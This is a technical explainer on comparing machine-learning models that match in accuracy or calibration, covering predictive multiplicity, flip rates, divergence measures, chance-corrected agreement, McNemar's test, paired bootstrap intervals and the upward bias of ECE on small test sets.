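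Suppose 100 people have two yes-or-no features, with 25 people for each combination, and the correct prediction is "positive" only when exactly one feature is "yes". A linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and applies a threshold, can be right on at most three of the four groups. Four such classifiers achieve this, each failing on a different group. Each has an accuracy of 75%, and any two disagree on 50 people, so the discrepancy is 50%. The four classifiers give conflicting predictions for every person, so the ambiguity is 100%. If each classifier gave every prediction a confidence of 0.75, all four would have the same confidence histogram and an ECE of 0.

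Marx and colleagues measured ambiguity and discrepancy on eight data sets used to predict outcomes, such as rearrest, for people in the US criminal justice system. They found the most accurate linear classifier they could, then searched for classifiers that made different predictions but had an error rate at most one percentage point higher. In the COMPAS data on 5,380 people, the best classifier was wrong on 32.7% of the training data, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%. Across the eight data sets, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. In separate COMPAS data on violent crime, ambiguity was 72.9% for African Americans and 37.2% for white people.

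The search was designed to find as much conflict as possible, so two models chosen in the ordinary way would usually disagree less. When the researchers instead fitted 1,100 classifiers to the first COMPAS dataset by varying two standard settings, ambiguity was only 10% and discrepancy 7%. The conflict also appeared in the test data, where the classifier that disagreed most with the best one differed from it on 15.1% of people. Its error rate there was 34.5%, against 33.4% for the best classifier.

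Marx and colleagues matched accuracy and compared only yes-or-no predictions. Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, extended the method to probabilities. They used logistic regression and considered a person's risk estimate conflicting if it changed by at least 20 percentage points. For models whose log loss was within 0.01 of the best, they found:

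| Data | Ambiguity | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 35.3% | 3.6% |
| Sleep apnoea | 95.8% | 1.2% |
| Rearrest (COMPAS) | 51.4% | 5.4% |

In the sleep apnoea data, the risk for 95.8% of patients could change by 20 points under some competing model (the ambiguity), but no single competing model that was found changed the risk by that much for more than 1.2% of patients. High ambiguity therefore doesn't mean that two models will disagree about most patients.

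### Medical image classifiers

Neural networks are too complex for an exhaustive search of this kind, so Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 networks and compared them. They trained several network designs on five sets of medical images, with 50 training runs for each combination. Every network started from weights trained on ImageNet. Within each group of 50, only the random starting weights of the last layer differed.

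Lockfisch and colleagues call nearly all the networks in each group equally valid, because their accuracies were statistically indistinguishable from the best one's. This condition is weaker than equal accuracy. The test set for breast ultrasound had only 156 images, and accuracy within one group differed by up to 16 percentage points. McNemar's test, which uses only the images on which exactly one of two networks is right, can be stricter. By this test, only 12.2% of the other ConvNeXt networks were indistinguishable from the best on the abdominal CT test images. The researchers did not match the networks on calibration.

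The share of images on which the 50 networks did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for ConvNeXt on blood cells to 50% for EfficientNetB2 on breast ultrasound. Like ambiguity, this share grows with the number of networks and can be much higher than the flip rate between two of them. If one network classifies an image differently from the other 49, the image counts toward this share, but two networks chosen at random disagree on it only 4% of the time.

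To test the effect of network size, the researchers compared EfficientNetB0, with 5.3 million parameters, and EfficientNetB4, with 19.5 million. An image is stable here if all 50 networks agree on it:

| Images | Accuracy, B0 to B4 | Change in share of stable images, percentage points | Images that became stable or unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 99.0% to 99.1% | −0.6 | 1.9% |
| Abdominal CT | 95.2% to 95.9% | −0.6 | 5.4% |
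| Chest X-rays | 83.0% to 82.8% | +0.1 | 5.2% |
| Retinal scans (OCT) | 86.7% to 91.1% | +9.9 | 14.3% |
| Breast ultrasound | 84.7% to 89.1% | +12.8 | 30.8% |

Larger networks agreed with each other more often than smaller ones where they were clearly more accurate, and about as often elsewhere. Earlier theoretical work suggested that more complex models might disagree more, because they can learn more complicated boundaries between classes. The last column shows that the overall rate of disagreement can stay nearly the same while the images that models disagree on change. On chest X-rays, the share of stable images was almost the same for both sizes, but 5.2% of the images were stable at one size and unstable at the other.

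Lockfisch and colleagues also combined networks into ensembles of two, five or ten that answered only if all members agreed, which left some images unanswered. Two ensembles contradicted each other less often than two single networks in most of the tests, and a larger share of their answers were right. The main exceptions were on breast ultrasound, where agreement fell for ResNet50 ensembles of every size and for EfficientNetB2 ensembles of five and ten. Ensembles also could not detect errors that all their members shared, and these errors remained common on chest X-rays.

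### Pairs with equal calibration

Few studies seem to match two models' ECE or confidence histograms first and then measure the models' disagreement, even among those from 2025 and 2026. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) reverses this order, comparing two models' calibration only on examples that both get right or both get wrong.

The closest match is the work of Watson-Daniels and colleagues, whose method also lets the user define competing models by ECE. Their example compares two classifiers on 400 artificial data points. The classifiers have ECEs of 17% and 16%, log losses of 0.41 and 0.42, and AUROCs for predicting the event of 0.88 and 0.89. They make the same yes-or-no prediction for every point, so the flip rate is 0. But for one point, the first gives the event a probability of 9.3% and the second gives it 40.0%, so they predict "no" with confidences of 0.907 and 0.600.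 The researchers chose this pair as an illustration, so it shows that such conflicts can occur but not how common they are.

The studies that matched only accuracy are still informative about models with equal ECE, because recalibration can change confidence without changing any answers. In *One Model, Two Precisions*, a correction fitted on separate questions reduced the ECE of the smaller model's 8-bit copy from 0.181 to 0.014. If a similar correction worked as well for the 6-bit copy, the two copies would have almost the same accuracy and ECE but would still answer 15.8% of the questions differently.

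## Measuring disagreement on matched inputs

Khan and Kevin T got the 15.8% by comparing the two copies' answers question by question. Counting changed answers is the simplest paired comparison, but it doesn't measure how far the probabilities moved. To measure that, an evaluator needs both models' probabilities on the same inputs.

### The procedure

A paired comparison keeps everything the same except the model:

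1. Run both models on the same inputs, and give each input an identifier.
2. Use the same preprocessing or prompt, the same list of classes and the same decoding settings (the rules for turning a language model's probabilities into text).
3. Store both full probability vectors under the input's identifier, with the true class if there is one.
4. Calculate the difference between the two models on each input.
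5. Only then plot or average the differences.

The models may receive the inputs in different orders, as *Beyond accuracy* notes, but the evaluator must be able to match their answers afterwards. Outsiders can compare models this way only if developers publish more than averages. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) therefore calls for publishing the model's prediction for every test item alongside benchmark scores.

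The total variation between two models depends on the list of classes. Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026) prove in *Accuracy is Not Enough* that merging classes can lower it but never raise it. In the earlier example, the two models gave cat, dog and toad the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), and the total variation was 0.5. If the evaluator merges cat and dog into "pet", both models give "pet" a probability of 0.9, and the total variation is 0.

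Qamar and colleagues compared five language models with their quantized copies, using a fixed question template. When they stored Teuken-7B at 4 bits, its accuracy on PIQA fell only from 68.9% to 68.7%, but 4.84% of its answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The total variation was much larger, at 0.560. It covers every token (a word or piece of a word) that could follow the prompt, while the changed answers are choices between the question's options, so much of the 0.560 may come from tokens that do not correspond to any answer.

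When two language models generate longer texts, their inputs stop matching once they write different words, because each model continues from its own text. Evaluators avoid this with teacher forcing. They fix one text in advance and, at each position, compute both models' probabilities for the next token given the same preceding words.

Rounding can also create disagreement. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) reports that the usual 16-bit number format left the two most probable tokens exactly tied at up to 6.2% of positions. Tiny disturbances can change the answer at a tie, so Felicio recalculated the final layer at 32 bits for the analyses that depended on near-ties.

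### Plotting the pairs

In a scatter plot of the two models' confidences, each input is a point, and inputs on which the models are equally confident lie on the diagonal. With thousands of inputs, the points overlap, so a joint histogram, which counts the points in each grid cell, is easier to read. In the photo-and-sketch example, all the photos fall at (0.9, 0.6) and all the sketches at (0.6, 0.9), both well off the diagonal.

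An input also lies on the diagonal if the models are equally confident in different classes. To reveal this disagreement, the evaluator can colour the points by whether the predicted classes match, or plot the probability of one fixed class.

Doctors face a similar problem when deciding whether a new instrument can replace an old one. Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, proposed plotting the difference between the two readings against their mean. In their example, 17 people blew into a large and a small peak flow meter, which measure how fast a person can breathe out. The points seemed close to the diagonal on a scatter plot, but the difference plot clearly showed that some pairs of readings differed by as much as 80 litres per minute.

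The Bland-Altman plot has horizontal lines at the mean difference and at two standard deviations above and below it. The outer lines are called the limits of agreement, and about 95% of the differences lie between them if the differences follow a normal distribution. For the flow meters, the mean difference was −2.1 litres per minute and the standard deviation was 38.8, so the limits were −79.7 and 75.5. Bland and Altman considered disagreement this large unacceptable for clinical use. They recommend deciding in advance how large a difference would matter.

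Differences in confidence are often far from normally distributed. In the photo-and-sketch example, half of them are +0.3 and half are −0.3. The standard deviation is 0.3, so the limits are −0.6 and 0.6, although no difference is larger than 0.3. Confidence also can't exceed 1, so if two models' mean confidence on an input is 0.95, they can differ by at most 0.1, but if it is 0.75, they can differ by up to 0.5. A single pair of limits will therefore usually be too wide for high-confidence inputs. It is safer to report the range containing the middle 95% of the differences, separately for several bands of mean confidence.

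### Why correlation is not agreement

The two flow meters' readings had a correlation of 0.94. A correlation is 1 whenever the points lie on a rising straight line, even if that line is not the diagonal. If one model's confidence is always 0.1 lower than another's, the correlation is 1, but the two never give the same confidence.

Correlation also depends on how varied the inputs are. The correlation between the meters was 0.94 for the whole group, but 0.88 for people with readings below 500 litres per minute and 0.90 for those with higher readings. Bland and Altman point out that it would be absurd to conclude that the meters agree worse in each half than overall. Adding very easy and very hard inputs to a test set can likewise raise the correlation between two classifiers' confidences.

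Lin's concordance coefficient, introduced in *A concordance correlation coefficient to evaluate reproducibility* (1989), measures how closely the points follow the diagonal itself. Penn State's *Concordance Correlation Coefficient for Measuring Agreement* gives the formula, here with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂:

concordance = 2 × covariance / (σ₁² + σ₂² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²)

The denominator is what the mean squared difference would be if the two sets of values were uncorrelated, as the derivation in NCSS's *Lins Concordance Correlation Coefficient* implies. The coefficient is 1 minus the ratio of the actual mean squared difference to that value. It is 1 if the two models always give the same confidence, 0 if their confidences are uncorrelated, and −1 in the photo-and-sketch example.

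Suppose one model's confidences are spread evenly between 0.6 and 1, and the other's are 0.1 lower on every input. Their correlation is 1 and their concordance is 0.73. If the first model's confidences were spread only between 0.9 and 1, the concordance would be 0.14, although the gap would still be 0.1 on every input. Concordance, like correlation, depends on how widely the confidences vary across the test set, so it helps to report the average gap as well.

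### Six inputs and three classes

Measures of disagreement can give very different impressions of the same data. Suppose two models give these probabilities for cat, dog and toad:

| Input | True class | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 |
| 2 | toad | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.20, 0.70, 0.10 |
| 3 | dog | 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 | 0.30, 0.50, 0.20 |
| 4 | cat | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 |
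| 5 | cat | 0.10, 0.46, 0.44 | 0.10, 0.44, 0.46 |
| 6 | toad | 0.30, 0.10, 0.60 | 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 |

Both models are right when their confidence is 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 or 0.5 and wrong when it is 0.7 or 0.46. They therefore have the same confidence histogram, the same accuracy and the same ECE with any choice of bins. Input by input, they differ as follows:

| Input | Confidence, A minus B | Different label | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon divergence | KL divergence |
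|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | yes | 0.50 | 0.212 | 0.626 |
| 3 | +0.30 | no | 0.30 | 0.075 | 0.197 |
| 4 | −0.30 | no | 0.30 | 0.075 | 0.233 |
| 5 | 0 | yes | 0.02 | 0.0003 | 0.0009 |
| 6 | 0 | no | 0.20 | 0.075 | 0.220 |
| All | 0 | 33% | 0.22 | 0.073 | 0.213 |

The mean signed difference in confidence is 0 because the differences on inputs 3 and 4 cancel out. It always equals the difference between the models' mean confidences, so it can be computed without pairing the outputs by input. The mean absolute difference, which requires pairing, is 0.10. It still misses the disagreement on inputs 2, 5 and 6, where the models have equal confidence but different probability vectors.

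The flip rate is 33%. It requires no true labels, and *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, calls it popular because it is simple and easy to interpret. It always lies between the difference and the sum of the models' error rates. Here each model is wrong on a third of the inputs, so the flip rate could have been anywhere from 0% to 67%. Its weakness is that it treats all label changes alike and ignores how much the probabilities change. On input 5 the label changes although the probabilities hardly move, while on input 4 they move a lot and the label stays the same.

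Total variation is above zero on every input where the vectors differ. It is never smaller than the difference in confidence, because changing the largest probability by 0.3 requires moving at least 0.3 of probability between answers. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh, 2026) uses 1 minus the total variation, which is the highest probability with which two models' randomly drawn answers can be made to match. On input 2, both models give at least 0.2 to cat, 0.2 to dog and 0.1 to toad, a total of 0.5, so their answers can match at most half the time.

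Helcig and colleagues treat a compressed language model's output as practically indistinguishable from the original's if this matching probability averages at least 0.99. Compressed models needed 5 to 6 bits per weight to meet that standard, but as few as 3.3 bits to keep benchmark accuracy within its normal random variation.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, weighted by the first model's probabilities a₁, a₂ and so on:

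KL = Σₖ aₖ ln(aₖ / bₖ)

KL divergence depends on which model comes first. Swapping the models and renaming the classes turns the vectors for input 3 into those for input 4, but the KL divergences are 0.197 and 0.233. KL divergence also has no upper limit, and very small probabilities can dominate it. If model B's probabilities for input 1 were 0.90, 0.0999 and 0.0001, the total variation would be 0.05, but the KL divergence would be 0.28, more than for input 3. If B gave a probability of 0 to any class that A gave a probability above 0, the KL divergence would be infinite.

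The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids these problems by averaging the KL divergences of the two models' probability vectors from their mean. It is symmetric and, with base-2 logarithms, lies between 0 and 1. Its values are harder to interpret than those of total variation, which is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one vector into the other.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. Chance-corrected measures compare the agreement with what one would expect from unrelated models:

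corrected agreement = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A value of 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Measures of this kind differ in what they count as agreement and as chance:

| Measure | Agreement | Chance | Value for the six inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa on labels | Same predicted class | Unrelated models that predict each class as often as these do | 0.50 |
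| Error consistency | Both right or both wrong | Unrelated models with the same accuracies | 1.00 |
| CAPA | Same class when drawn at random from each model's probabilities | Unrelated models with the same average probability for the true class | 0.16 |

Error consistency is Cohen's kappa applied to right and wrong answers. If the models have accuracies a and b, the agreement expected by chance is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). This is 82% for two models with 90% accuracy and 50% for two models with 50% accuracy, so an observed agreement of 82% is at chance level for the first pair but 32 percentage points above it for the second.

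High accuracy forces models to agree and limits how negative error consistency can be. By the limits on shared right answers given earlier, two models with 95% accuracy must both be right or both be wrong on at least 90% of the inputs. Even if they share no errors, their error consistency is only −0.05. It can fall to −0.33 if both models have 75% accuracy, and it can reach −1 only if both have 50% accuracy. In the photo-and-sketch example, it lies between −0.33 and 0.2, depending on how many errors the models share.

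*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* gives a way to interpret error consistency when two models are equally accurate. If one model copies 60% of the other's results and is otherwise right or wrong independently of it, error consistency is 0.6. But the measure is undefined if both models are perfect, and it is 0 if only one is, however accurate the other may be.

The value of 1.00 for the six inputs shows another weakness. The models are wrong on the same two inputs but give different wrong answers, which error consistency counts as agreement. It also ignores probabilities. Goel and colleagues designed CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement) to fix both problems for multiple-choice questions. The observed agreement on a question is the probability that answers drawn independently from the two models match, Σₖ aₖbₖ. For chance agreement, let ā and b̄ be the models' average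 probabilities for the correct option. With K options per question,

expected = ā b̄ + (1 − ā)(1 − b̄) / (K − 1)

The formula for expected agreement assumes that unrelated models spread the remaining probability evenly over the wrong options. For the six inputs, the observed agreement is 0.473, ā and b̄ are both 0.5, and the expected agreement is 0.375. CAPA is therefore 0.098 / 0.625 = 0.16.

CAPA can't reach 1 unless the models are certain of their answers. Comparing model A with itself gives 0.27, because two answers drawn from the same uncertain probabilities often differ. A CAPA of 0.16 therefore indicates more similarity than its distance from 1 suggests. CAPA can also overstate similarity because of its assumption about wrong options. If one wrong option is especially plausible, two unrelated models may both favour it, and CAPA will count this as similarity beyond chance.

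Goel and colleagues used CAPA to study language models that grade other models' answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). For all nine graders tested, models with higher CAPA relative to the grader received better marks, even after controlling for accuracy.

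Chance correction is useful for testing whether models share more errors than their accuracy would predict. Someone who wants to replace one model with another needs the uncorrected flip rate, because users will notice changed answers whether or not chance would predict them.

### From divergence to changed answers

Reports on compressed language models often give an average KL divergence from the original rather than a flip rate. Felicio examined how well KL divergence and total variation indicate the number of changed answers, using 802 altered copies of 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The nine types of alteration included rounding the weights, deleting weights or whole layers, and adding random noise. Each copy and its original processed the same text with teacher forcing, and Felicio counted a flip wherever their most probable next tokens differed.

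The flip rate was close to the average total variation. The median ratio of flips to total variation was 1.05, and 95% of the copies fell between 0.89 and 1.29. An average total variation of 0.04 therefore corresponds to flips at about 4% of positions. This holds only for averages, since among the six inputs above, input 6 has a total variation of 0.20 and no flip, while input 5 has a total variation of 0.02 and a flip.

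A simplified case shows why the ratio can be close to 1. Suppose only two tokens compete, and the gap between their probabilities is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Compression moves a small probability t from one token to the other, in a random direction, so the total variation is t. The leading token changes if the gap was less than 2t and the leader lost probability. The gap is less than 2t at a fraction 2t of positions, and the leader loses probability at half of those, so the flip rate is also t.

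Real text differs from this case in two ways that largely cancel out, though nothing guarantees that they will. Close calls are more common, which adds flips, but other tokens' probabilities also move, which adds total variation. Felicio proves that a flip requires a total variation of at least half the gap between the top two tokens. The resulting upper limit on the flip rate is loose, and the median copy had only 16% of the flips it allows.

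The number of flips scales with the square root of KL divergence. A small disturbance of size ε shifts the gap between the top two tokens in proportion to ε, but KL divergence grows in proportion to ε². Halving the KL divergence therefore reduces flips by only about 29%. Some Gemma 3 models trained to tolerate 4-bit storage had 29% to 57% of the KL divergence of ordinary 4-bit copies, but 55% to 77% of the flips.

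For one model on one text collection, the same square-root curve fitted all nine kinds of alteration to within 5.5%. But the number of flips for a given KL divergence varied about fourfold between models and texts, mainly because KL is averaged over tokens before taking the square root. Suppose every token in one text has a KL divergence of 0.01, while in a second text 4% of tokens have 0.25 and the rest have 0. Both texts average 0.01. If flips at each token are proportional to the square root of its KL divergence, the first text has five times as many flips, because its square roots average 0.1 and the second text's average 0.02. Maths problems resemble the second text, since most of their tokens can be predicted with near certainty.

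This makes KL divergences from different reports hard to compare. Felicio took pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10% and counted how often the copy with more flips had the lower divergence:

| Copies compared | KL divergence | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same text collection | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Same model, different text collections | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Different models and text collections | 10.8% | 1.3% |

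Felicio then registered predictions before generating new data to test them. On Python code, the ratio of flips to total variation was between 0.98 and 1.05 for all eight models, as predicted. Three predictions about KL each failed for at least half of the models, and the prediction that different kinds of alteration would share a curve failed for all eight.

A second test used three new models and compression software from real deployments. The ratio stayed within the expected range for 37 of the 38 models compressed with this software. But when Felicio also included simulated compression, the median ratio on code fell to 0.91 for Mistral-Nemo, and Granite's result was 0.987, just below its registered minimum of 0.99. Predicting flips on one text collection from total variation and flips on another gave median errors of 9.5% to 15.6%, and Mistral-Nemo exceeded the registered limit of 10%.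 Using KL divergence instead of total variation gave errors of 34% to 53%. The common 8-bit format FP8 remains untested because its software produced invalid numbers in 10 of 12 runs.

The square-root relation also fails under extreme compression. With 2-bit weights, the most probable token changed at 94% to 100% of positions, so these flips could hardly become more frequent as KL divergence rose. Total variation still tracked the flip rate to within 25%.

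Most of these results concern altered copies of one model, but Felicio also compared 20 pairs of different models, mostly a small and a large model from the same family. Total variation predicted their flip rates with an average error of 3.6%. Felicio did not test image classifiers or models with few classes. If both models are available, Felicio recommends counting flips directly, which takes no more work than calculating a divergence.

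Neither flips nor divergence shows whether the changes are harmful. Two compressed copies of Gemma-3-4B had the same KL divergence on maths problems and nearly the same flip rate, but one lost 33.3 percentage points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8.

### Scale and ranking

Recalibrating each model can remove some differences in confidence. Suppose three models predict the same class for each of three inputs, with these confidences:

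| Input | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.62 |

The average gap between A and B is 0.13, and so is the gap between A and C. But B's logits are exactly twice A's, so temperature scaling with a temperature of 2 makes B identical to A. C ranks the inputs in the opposite order from A, so no correction that preserves the order of each model's confidences can make C match A.

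The evaluator can distinguish the two kinds of difference by fitting a temperature for each model on separate labelled data, then measuring the average gap again on the test inputs. The reduction in the gap is the part due to scale. The rest comes from ranking, label disagreement and any distortion that a single temperature can't correct. The split is approximate because, with more than two classes, temperature scaling can change the order of the inputs somewhat.

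An evaluator without labels can replace each confidence with its rank among that model's confidences, then compare the models' ranks on each input. Models A and B then rank the inputs in the same order, while C ranks them in the reverse order. Corrections that give almost every input the same confidence are unsuitable here because they shrink the gap by discarding the ranking.

In the photo-and-sketch example, both models are already calibrated, so the whole gap of 0.3 remains. The cardiovascular risk models differed both by a systematic shift and by a wide spread of risks among patients with similar QRISK3 scores.

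In *Soft information from neural-network logits and correlation-aware matching gaps*, Dentelski (2026) measured the effect of scale for two programs that correct errors in quantum computers. Both receive the same error measurements, decide whether a stored bit has flipped, and return a confidence. One is a neural network. The other is a matching program, which finds the most likely set of errors behind each possible answer and bases its confidence on how much more likely the better set is than the other.

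For the smallest system, Dentelski could calculate the exact probabilities and so measure each program's KL divergence from them. Multiplying all of the network's logits by the best single factor reduced its divergence from 2.22 to 0.79 thousandths of a bit, so scale accounted for 64% of it. The same kind of correction reduced the matching program's divergence by only 1%, from 16.97 to 16.80.

For larger systems, Dentelski tested the ranking by keeping each program's answers and swapping the confidences. In the largest system, the AUROC for detecting the matching program's errors was 0.992 with its own confidences and 0.980 with the network's. For detecting the network's errors, it was 0.990 with the network's own confidences and 0.976 with the matching program's. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so rescaling them could not close these gaps.

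Much of this loss was caused by runs where the programs gave different answers. These were less than 1% of runs on this system, but they included many of the errors, and a high confidence taken from the other program supported the opposite answer. When Dentelski made the other program's confidence negative wherever the answers differed, the AUROC rose from 0.980 to 0.990 for the matching program's errors and from 0.976 to 0.995 for the network's.

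## Telling disagreement from noise

Some of the difference between two models on a test set may be due to chance. Another test set would give a somewhat different result, and a model can give different outputs when run twice on the same input. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the first data noise and the second prediction noise.

### The standard error of a difference

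Suppose two models each classify 1,000 inputs and get about 80% right. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0, each model's scores have a standard deviation of about √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4.

The standard error is the typical amount by which an average would vary from one test set to another. Variances (squared standard deviations) of independent values add up, so the sum of n scores has variance nσ², and their average has variance σ²/n. If each model had its own separate test set, the variances of the two averages would also add up:

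standard error = √(σ₁²/n + σ₂²/n) = √(0.16/1000 + 0.16/1000) = 0.018

When both models classify the same inputs, we can subtract their scores on each input first. The variance of these differences depends on the correlation ρ between the scores. If ρ is 0.8, it is

σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂ = 0.16 + 0.16 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.16 = 0.064

The paired standard error is √(0.064/1000) = 0.008, less than half the unpaired standard error. Hard inputs lower both models' scores, and subtracting one model's score from the other's on each input removes this shared variation. Without pairing, the evaluator would need 5,000 inputs per model for the same precision.

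Pairing reduces the standard error only if the correlation is positive. In the photo-and-sketch example, the two models' confidences have a correlation of −1. For 200 pictures drawn at random, the paired formula correctly gives a standard error of 0.021 for the mean difference in confidence, while treating the models as independent gives 0.015, which is too low. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, expects positive correlations between language models' scores even when the models are unrelated, because the same questions tend to be hard for them.

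For two models with about 50% accuracy on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang gives a typical standard error of the difference in accuracy of 6 percentage points without pairing and 4 with it. The standard error falls to 1 or 2 points if the evaluator also averages several answers to each question, which reduces the prediction noise.

### McNemar's test

McNemar's test checks for a difference in accuracy using only the inputs on which exactly one model is right. Suppose the 1,000 inputs divide up like this:

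| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model A right | 768 | 40 |
| Model A wrong | 24 | 168 |

If the models were equally accurate in general, each of the 64 inputs that separate them would be equally likely to favour A or B, like a coin toss. The difference between heads and tails in 64 tosses has a standard deviation of √64 = 8. Here the difference is 40 − 24 = 16, or two standard deviations:

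z = (40 − 24) / √(40 + 24) = 2

Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 5% of the time. Dividing these counts by 1,000 gives an accuracy difference of 0.016 and a standard error of 0.008, the paired value from above. With the unpaired standard error of 0.018, the same difference would look like noise.

McNemar's test compares how many answers changed from right to wrong with how many changed from wrong to right, so it can find no difference in accuracy however many answers change. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, compressed Clef, a decision model with 27 billion parameters, to 4 bits and asked both versions 31,275 questions. The compressed copy gave a different answer to 1,000 of them. It was wrong on 436 that the original got right, and right on 430 that the original got wrong. This gives z = 6/√866 = 0.2, so the test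 finds no sign of a difference in accuracy. The test ignores the other 134 changes, which were from one wrong answer to another.

A similar result can also mean that few answers changed. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) ran Laya with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers, which changed between 1 and 14 of 1,494 answers, depending on the format and the model version. McNemar's test gave p-values of 0.50 or higher, so chance would produce an imbalance at least this large half the time or more. Clef's p-value is about 0.84. Evaluators should therefore report the number of changed answers beside the test.

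### The paired bootstrap

ECE is not an average of separate scores for each input, so the formulas above don't apply to it. The bootstrap estimates its uncertainty by drawing many new test sets from the existing one. For a difference in ECE between two models, it works like this:

1. Make one row per input, containing both models' confidences and whether each model was right.
2. Draw as many rows as there are inputs, at random and with replacement. Some rows will appear several times and others not at all.
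3. Calculate both models' ECE on the drawn rows, using the same bins, and subtract.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few thousand times.
5. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

Drawing whole rows keeps the two models' outputs for each input together. If the evaluator sampled separately for each model, the shared variation would no longer cancel out and the interval would usually be too wide.

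Khan and Tiwari used this method to compare compressed copies of Laya with the original. Rounding the weights to 4 bits in small groups changed 82 of 1,494 answers, or 5.5%, but ECE changed by only −0.43 percentage points, with an interval from −1.47 to +0.65. Deleting the top six of the model's 28 layers changed only 11 answers but raised ECE by 33.3 points, with an interval from 30.2 to 35.9.

### Related inputs

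All three methods assume the inputs are independent, but many test sets contain several questions about one text, or one question in several languages. If the ten questions about each passage always had the same result, 1,000 questions would provide only as much information as 100, and the true standard error would be about 3.2 (√10) times the calculated one.

Miller found an error almost this large on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Treating the questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.44 percentage points for a model's score, while allowing for shared passages gave 1.34 points. On MGSM, which contains maths questions in several languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

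For a paired comparison, the correction adds up the differences within each passage before squaring them. If dᵢ is the difference on question i and d̄ is the average difference, then

standard error = (1/n) × √( Σ over passages of [ Σ within the passage of (dᵢ − d̄) ]² )

In the bootstrap, the evaluator draws each passage together with all its questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does the same for reworded questions, drawing each question together with all its paraphrases. The ordinary McNemar test does not account for related questions, so the clustered standard error is a better choice for comparing accuracy on them.

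### Why ECE is too high on small test sets

Sampling noise also biases ECE upward, which a standard error does not capture. A perfectly calibrated model with a confidence of 0.8 on each of 100 inputs will rarely get exactly 80 right. The standard deviation of its accuracy is 0.4/√100 = 0.04, and the average absolute gap between its accuracy and confidence is about 0.8 times that, or 0.032. ECE averages absolute gaps, so chance gaps in different bins cannot cancel. If 1,000 inputs fill ten bins with about this much variation in each, ECE will average about 0.03 even though the true calibration error is 0.

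Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this bias by simulating models with known true calibration error. Their measure squares the gaps before averaging and then takes the square root, but the bias arises in the same way. The bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models. With fewer than 500 inputs, they could reliably detect only calibration errors above 10%, and detecting an error of 2% required more than 10,000 inputs. Bins with equal numbers of inputs gave less bias than bins of equal width.

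Equal estimates of expected calibration error (ECE) are weak evidence that two models are equally well calibrated. In one simulation with 200 inputs, a measured ECE of 12% corresponded to a true calibration error of either 5% or 8%, depending on how the model's confidence was distributed.

Models with identical confidence histograms can also seem closer in calibration than they are, because the upward bias in measured ECE shrinks as the true ECE grows. Suppose one model is perfectly calibrated and another is overconfident by 0.02 in every bin. With the ten bins above, their measured ECEs would average about 0.032 and 0.037. The true difference of 0.020 would appear as 0.005, which is less than the typical chance variation in either measurement.

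The bias also affects the bootstrap, because the original test set already contains chance gaps and each new draw adds more. Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024), in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error*, found that the coverage of bootstrap intervals for one model's ECE was too low when the true value was small. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, define coverage as the share of possible test sets for which the interval contains the true value.

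For a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease, the bootstrap interval for the ECE ran from 2.97% to 11.30%, which suggests miscalibration. Sun and colleagues' corrected interval ran from 0% to 8.27%, so the model could be perfectly calibrated. Subtracting one model's ECE from another's should cancel some of the bias if the models have similar confidence histograms and similar calibration, but the bias will not cancel fully if one model is much better calibrated.

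### Noise that does not cancel

Averaging absolute differences in confidence does not remove noise. Suppose someone runs one model twice, and each run adds random variation with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every confidence. The differences between the runs then have a standard deviation of 0.02 × √2 = 0.028. As the test set grows, their signed average approaches 0, but their absolute average approaches 0.023. Flip rates behave similarly, because a changed answer on one input cannot cancel a change on another.

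Comparing each model with a rerun of itself, using the same measure of disagreement, gives the noise floor. Only disagreement above that floor is evidence that the models differ.

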